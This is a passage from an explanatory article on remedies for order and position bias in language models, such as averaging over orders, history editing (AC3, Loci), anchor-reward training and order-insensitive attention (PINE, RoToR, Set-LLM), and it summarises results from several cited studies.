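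In an extreme case from Kireyev's results, Llama 3.2 1B chose the first hotel every time, so averaging its choices across the two orders produces a tie for every pair. That removes the bias but leaves no information about the hotels. Sampling answers at random from the five models that followed position didn't recover usable preferences either.

Instead of averaging, a service can pass the case to a person when the two verdicts differ, as they do in the table. But the verdicts can agree and still be wrong. With a bonus of only 0.2 nats, the model would blame the tenant in both orders, at log-odds of 0.6 and 0.2, although the overlooked report should have reversed the verdict. Comparing the model's explanations may help more than comparing its verdicts, since the explanation from one order may mention a flaw that the other omits.

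With more than a few items, a service can average over a random sample of orders, as Wu and colleagues showed in *Bias by Necessity*.

When a model chooses from a lettered list, removing the letters also reduces the influence of order. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads images and text, on 191 questions. With lettered options, it gave the same answer in every order for 17.3 per cent of questions. When they removed the letters and scored the answers' content directly, this rose to 61.3 per cent, and average accuracy increased from 40.3 to 46.6 per cent. Much of the effect had come from the labels, but the order of the content still changed the model's answer for more than a third of questions.

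### Waiting for all the offers

An assistant can still buy before the other quotes arrive, even with shuffling or averaging. To prevent this, the software has to hold the quotes until a deadline and then show them together. This delays the purchase, so an urgent repair needs a short deadline. The software can still record when each quote came in.

A transcript in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows how much an agent can lose by ending its search early. A model selling an item to three buyers received opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50, which a rule of the experiment kept close together. It dealt only with the highest bidder, who could pay $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After training, the seller tried its full price of $34.99 on all three buyers before choosing one. It captured 84.7 per cent of the available gain from trade in its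 run, while the untrained seller captured 1.5 per cent. The untrained seller was misled by a slightly higher bid rather than an earlier one, so the result supports looking at all the offers but does not test the effect of order.

### Editing the conversation history

When a model clings to its own first answer, rearranging the user's statements won't help much. Deleting its earlier replies can help, as experiments in a previous section showed, but it also deletes anything that exists only in those replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests a more careful method, called AC3, in which a second model edits the history before the main model replies:

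1. The second model reads only the user's messages and works out what the user now wants.
2. It compares the main model's earlier replies with that specification and lists what is right and what is wrong.
3. It either adds this analysis to the conversation or replaces the history with the specification and the work it judged correct. The replacement is called Reset.

The table gives GPT-5.4's scores in three settings. In the first, the user's messages contain the whole task. In the second, the user works on a problem with the model through ordinary follow-up messages. In the third, the model diagnoses phone faults with software tools, and the tools' results appear only in the model's own turns.

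| Setting | Full history | Replies deleted | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task split across user messages | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Working together on a problem | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Using tools | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

Deleting the replies made tool-use performance collapse, because the agent kept repeating checks it had already made. A cautious version of Reset avoided the collapse, but no version of AC3 beat the full history on tool use. The differences in the middle row are at most three problems out of 40.

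The first row comes from problems selected for their difficulty, which can exaggerate an improvement. But on a complete set of 107 database problems, a smaller model scored 56.1 per cent with the full history, 69.2 per cent with its replies deleted and 75.7 per cent with Reset. An ordinary summary of the conversation gave no improvement because it kept the earlier mistakes. The mathematics results are less convincing because the second model's analysis already contained the answer in 47 per cent of cases, and the gain disappeared in the rest.

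The second model is also vulnerable to anchoring. When it could see the earlier replies while working out what the user wanted, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent in mathematics and from 53 to 11 per cent in coding. Telling it to ignore those replies did not solve the problem, so the software has to hide them.

Reset removed the false statement 97.6 per cent of the time but usually lost the true one too when the experimenters planted one of each in the earlier replies. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the mistake. Suppose a traveller says "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records "before 6 p.m." by mistake, and the traveller rejects the flight it proposes. Their method, Loci, assigns a probability to each flight the traveller might want. It then scores each recorded constraint for suspicion by adding up the probabilities of the flights that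 the constraint rules out. If flights after 6 p.m. have a total probability of 70 per cent, the mistaken constraint scores 0.7.

Loci removes a constraint with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and keeps the rest. Compared with the strongest alternative in each area tested, it reduced the extra turns needed to recover from a failure by 46 to 79 per cent. It needs a definite set of things the user might want and a clear sign of failure, such as a rejected proposal, but there may be no such sign in a dispute over who broke a boiler.

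### Training against the pull of earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, aim to make the model itself less influenced by its earlier answers. They used GPT-4o to trace errors in conversations about problems that the models could usually solve when given everything in a single message. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90 per cent of the errors to the models' earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the final reply.

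Their training method uses the model's own ability on complete instructions as a guide:

1. Split mathematics problems across several messages and collect the model's conversations.
2. Keep those where the model does better with all the facts in one message than with the conversation.
3. Have the model write a group of G alternative final replies to each conversation.
4. Reward each reply, then adjust the model to make the better-rewarded replies more likely.

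The reward has two parts:

Reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus anchor reward ÷ G

The anchor reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the reply's tokens when it reads the complete problem in one message, without the conversation. A three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.71. In a group of eight, that adds only 0.09, so a wrong reply can't outscore a correct one. The anchor reward favours replies that make sense given the facts alone over those that make sense only as a continuation of earlier mistakes.

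Each score in the table is an average over three tests. In two of them, one on mathematics and one on coding, the facts arrive gradually. The third uses mathematics problems in which the user corrects false information. "Correctness only" refers to the same kind of training without the anchor.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
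| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

The anchor helped every model, but rewarding correct answers alone produced 60 to 88 per cent of each improvement. Training on mathematics also improved coding, which suggests that what the models learned applies beyond one subject.

The method preserves some legitimate effects of order. Three of the four models used corrections best after training with the anchor, while the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, used them slightly better when trained on correctness alone. After training, the model's last reply still resembled its previous one when the conversation had been going well, but less so when the conversation had not.

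The anchor may pass on another order effect, because the single message has to present the facts in some order. If the original model favours the first fact in that message, training towards its judgement could preserve that preference. Chen and colleagues did not test conflicting claims.

### Making the model insensitive to order

A more radical remedy changes how the model reads. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce PINE, a method that needs no training. Someone first has to mark the items whose order should not matter, such as the landlord's and the tenant's accounts. Then, in every layer of the model:

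1. Each account can draw on the other, although words within an account still draw only on earlier words.
2. The method calculates how relevant the accounts are to each other without using any position information.
3. While processing an account, the model treats it as the last one and places the others before it, with the most relevant closest.
4. While processing the question and writing its answer, the model orders the accounts by relevance in the same way.

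None of these steps uses the original order, so in theory the output is identical whichever account the user pastes first.

PINE improved judgements between two answers, especially in reasoning tasks, where it raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.9 to 87.6 per cent. Across all tasks the gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and Qwen1.5-72B lost about one point. On the reasoning tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 73.4 per cent with PINE and 69.0 per cent with averaging over orders. When Llama-3-70B searched documents for a fact, PINE raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20. PINE took about twice as long as normal to compare two answers and eight times as long to read 20 documents.

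Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, found that the original order of the documents could still affect PINE's results in practice, though in theory it should not. With 30 documents, PINE's relevance scores were often so close that the computer rounded them to the same number, which left 42 per cent of the documents tied and let the original order influence the result. RoToR replaces relevance with one fixed ordering, such as alphabetical order, and rotates it so that each document comes last in turn. This removed the ties and cut the running time for 30 documents by 43 per cent.

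Publishers might still be able to manipulate an alphabetical order. They can't gain by moving a page up the original list, but they might gain by changing its opening words, much as tradespeople once chose names beginning with "AAA" for the telephone directory. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, though they found that reversing the alphabetical order changed accuracy only slightly.

Insensitivity to order is a fault when order matters, as it does with "None of the above", which makes no sense as the first option. On a general knowledge test with some such questions, RoToR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 65.5 to 62.8 per cent. Yoon and colleagues then ran both the normal and the order-insensitive versions and took the more confident answer, with a bonus for the normal one. Accuracy recovered to 65.7 per cent, but reversing the options lowered the combined system's score by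 3.4 points, almost as much as the normal model's 3.5.

Other designs give each item the same position numbers and stop the items from drawing on one another. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) proves that this makes the output independent of order, although the guarantee holds only if the computer uses more precise arithmetic than usual. The items must be kept separate because if "Paris is great" and "London is awful" shared position numbers and could mix freely, the model couldn't tell which city is great and which is awful. But the separation also means that the model can't read the tenant's account in light of the landlord's, and can compare them only when it processes later text.

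Such changes disrupt what a model has learned, so it needs further training. Cheng and colleagues restore some of the lost accuracy by training the altered model to match the original model's answers. Across three small models, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.95 to 4.20 percentage points. When the items were an image and a question about it, letting the model use each to interpret the other usually gave better accuracy than processing them separately. The same may be true of conflicting accounts, since each can contain a reply to the other.

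*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified model, with a causal mask and only attention layers, can't learn to rearrange its input into a standard order, which could have made its answers less sensitive to the original order. Any real rearrangement moves something from a later place to an earlier one, and the mask stops information from travelling in that direction. The proof doesn't rule out other methods or other kinds of network. Ordinary software can sort the items before the model reads them, but the model may still favour whichever comes first after sorting.

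### Instructions and longer reasoning

Telling a model to take everything into account doesn't reliably reduce the influence of order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested three prompts on tasks where models had to process many items. One stressed that every item counted, one suggested working in groups and adding up the results, and one had the model write its own instructions. None consistently improved accuracy across the three models, and large differences between the best and worst orders remained. *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that prompting, step-by-step reasoning and training varied in how well they reduced order effects. Guo and Vosoughi, who wrote it, advise users to keep prompts short, offer two choices instead of many and put crucial information first. Putting crucial information first doesn't reduce primacy, and could backfire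 with a model that favours later text.

The evidence that longer reasoning reduces order effects is stronger for questions with a known answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* measured how much accuracy on exam questions depended on which letter was correct. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters from 12.1 to 2.7 percentage points for the largest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with this prompt. The version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering depended less on position than the standard version.

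Reasoning can instead increase position bias when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in choices that reveal preferences such as risk aversion. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.384 to 1.520 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.717 to 2.134 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, it went from 0.305 to −1.141, so the bias reversed direction. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more consistent, which can inflate every estimate of this kind, but greater consistency can't explain the reversal.

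A dispute between two accounts may have a less clear answer than an exam question but a clearer one than a matter of taste. Reasoning may help the model find a contradiction in one of the accounts, but if they are equally plausible, the model may just justify the one it already favours.

### Comparing the remedies

Some of the remedies keep order information that a model should use, and others discard it. Few of the tests of these remedies involved deciding which of two claims to believe.

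| Remedy | Legitimate order information | Main cost | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Kept if software preserves dates, replies and corrections | Very little, but chance affects each case | Mostly a control in experiments |
| Both orders, then average or abstain | Kept on the same condition | Two runs or more, and sometimes a person's time | Mainly choices between options |
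| Waiting for all offers | Kept if software records arrival times | Delay | Indirect evidence from bargaining |
| AC3 | Keeps users' revisions, may lose useful replies | Extra model calls | Tasks spread over a conversation |
| Loci | Keeps constraints it does not suspect | Extra questions to the user | Working out what a user wants |
| Training with an anchor | Keeps corrections | Retraining | Mathematics, coding and summaries |
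| PINE and RoToR | Lost between marked items, unless the text states it | Slower answers | Judging answers and finding facts |
| Set-LLM and shared positions | Lost between marked items, unless the text states it | Retraining | Mainly multiple choice |
| Longer reasoning | Kept | More time and computing | Exam questions and preferences |

The health experiment by Han and colleagues, which used pairs of conflicting documents, would be a good test of PINE or RoToR on claims. With either method, swapping the documents should change none of the answers, so accuracy would be the useful measure. The original models averaged 77 per cent across the two orders, and an order-insensitive version would have to beat that to do more than average out the effect of order. To show that reading both documents had helped, it would have to beat 82.4 per cent, the models' average with no documents.
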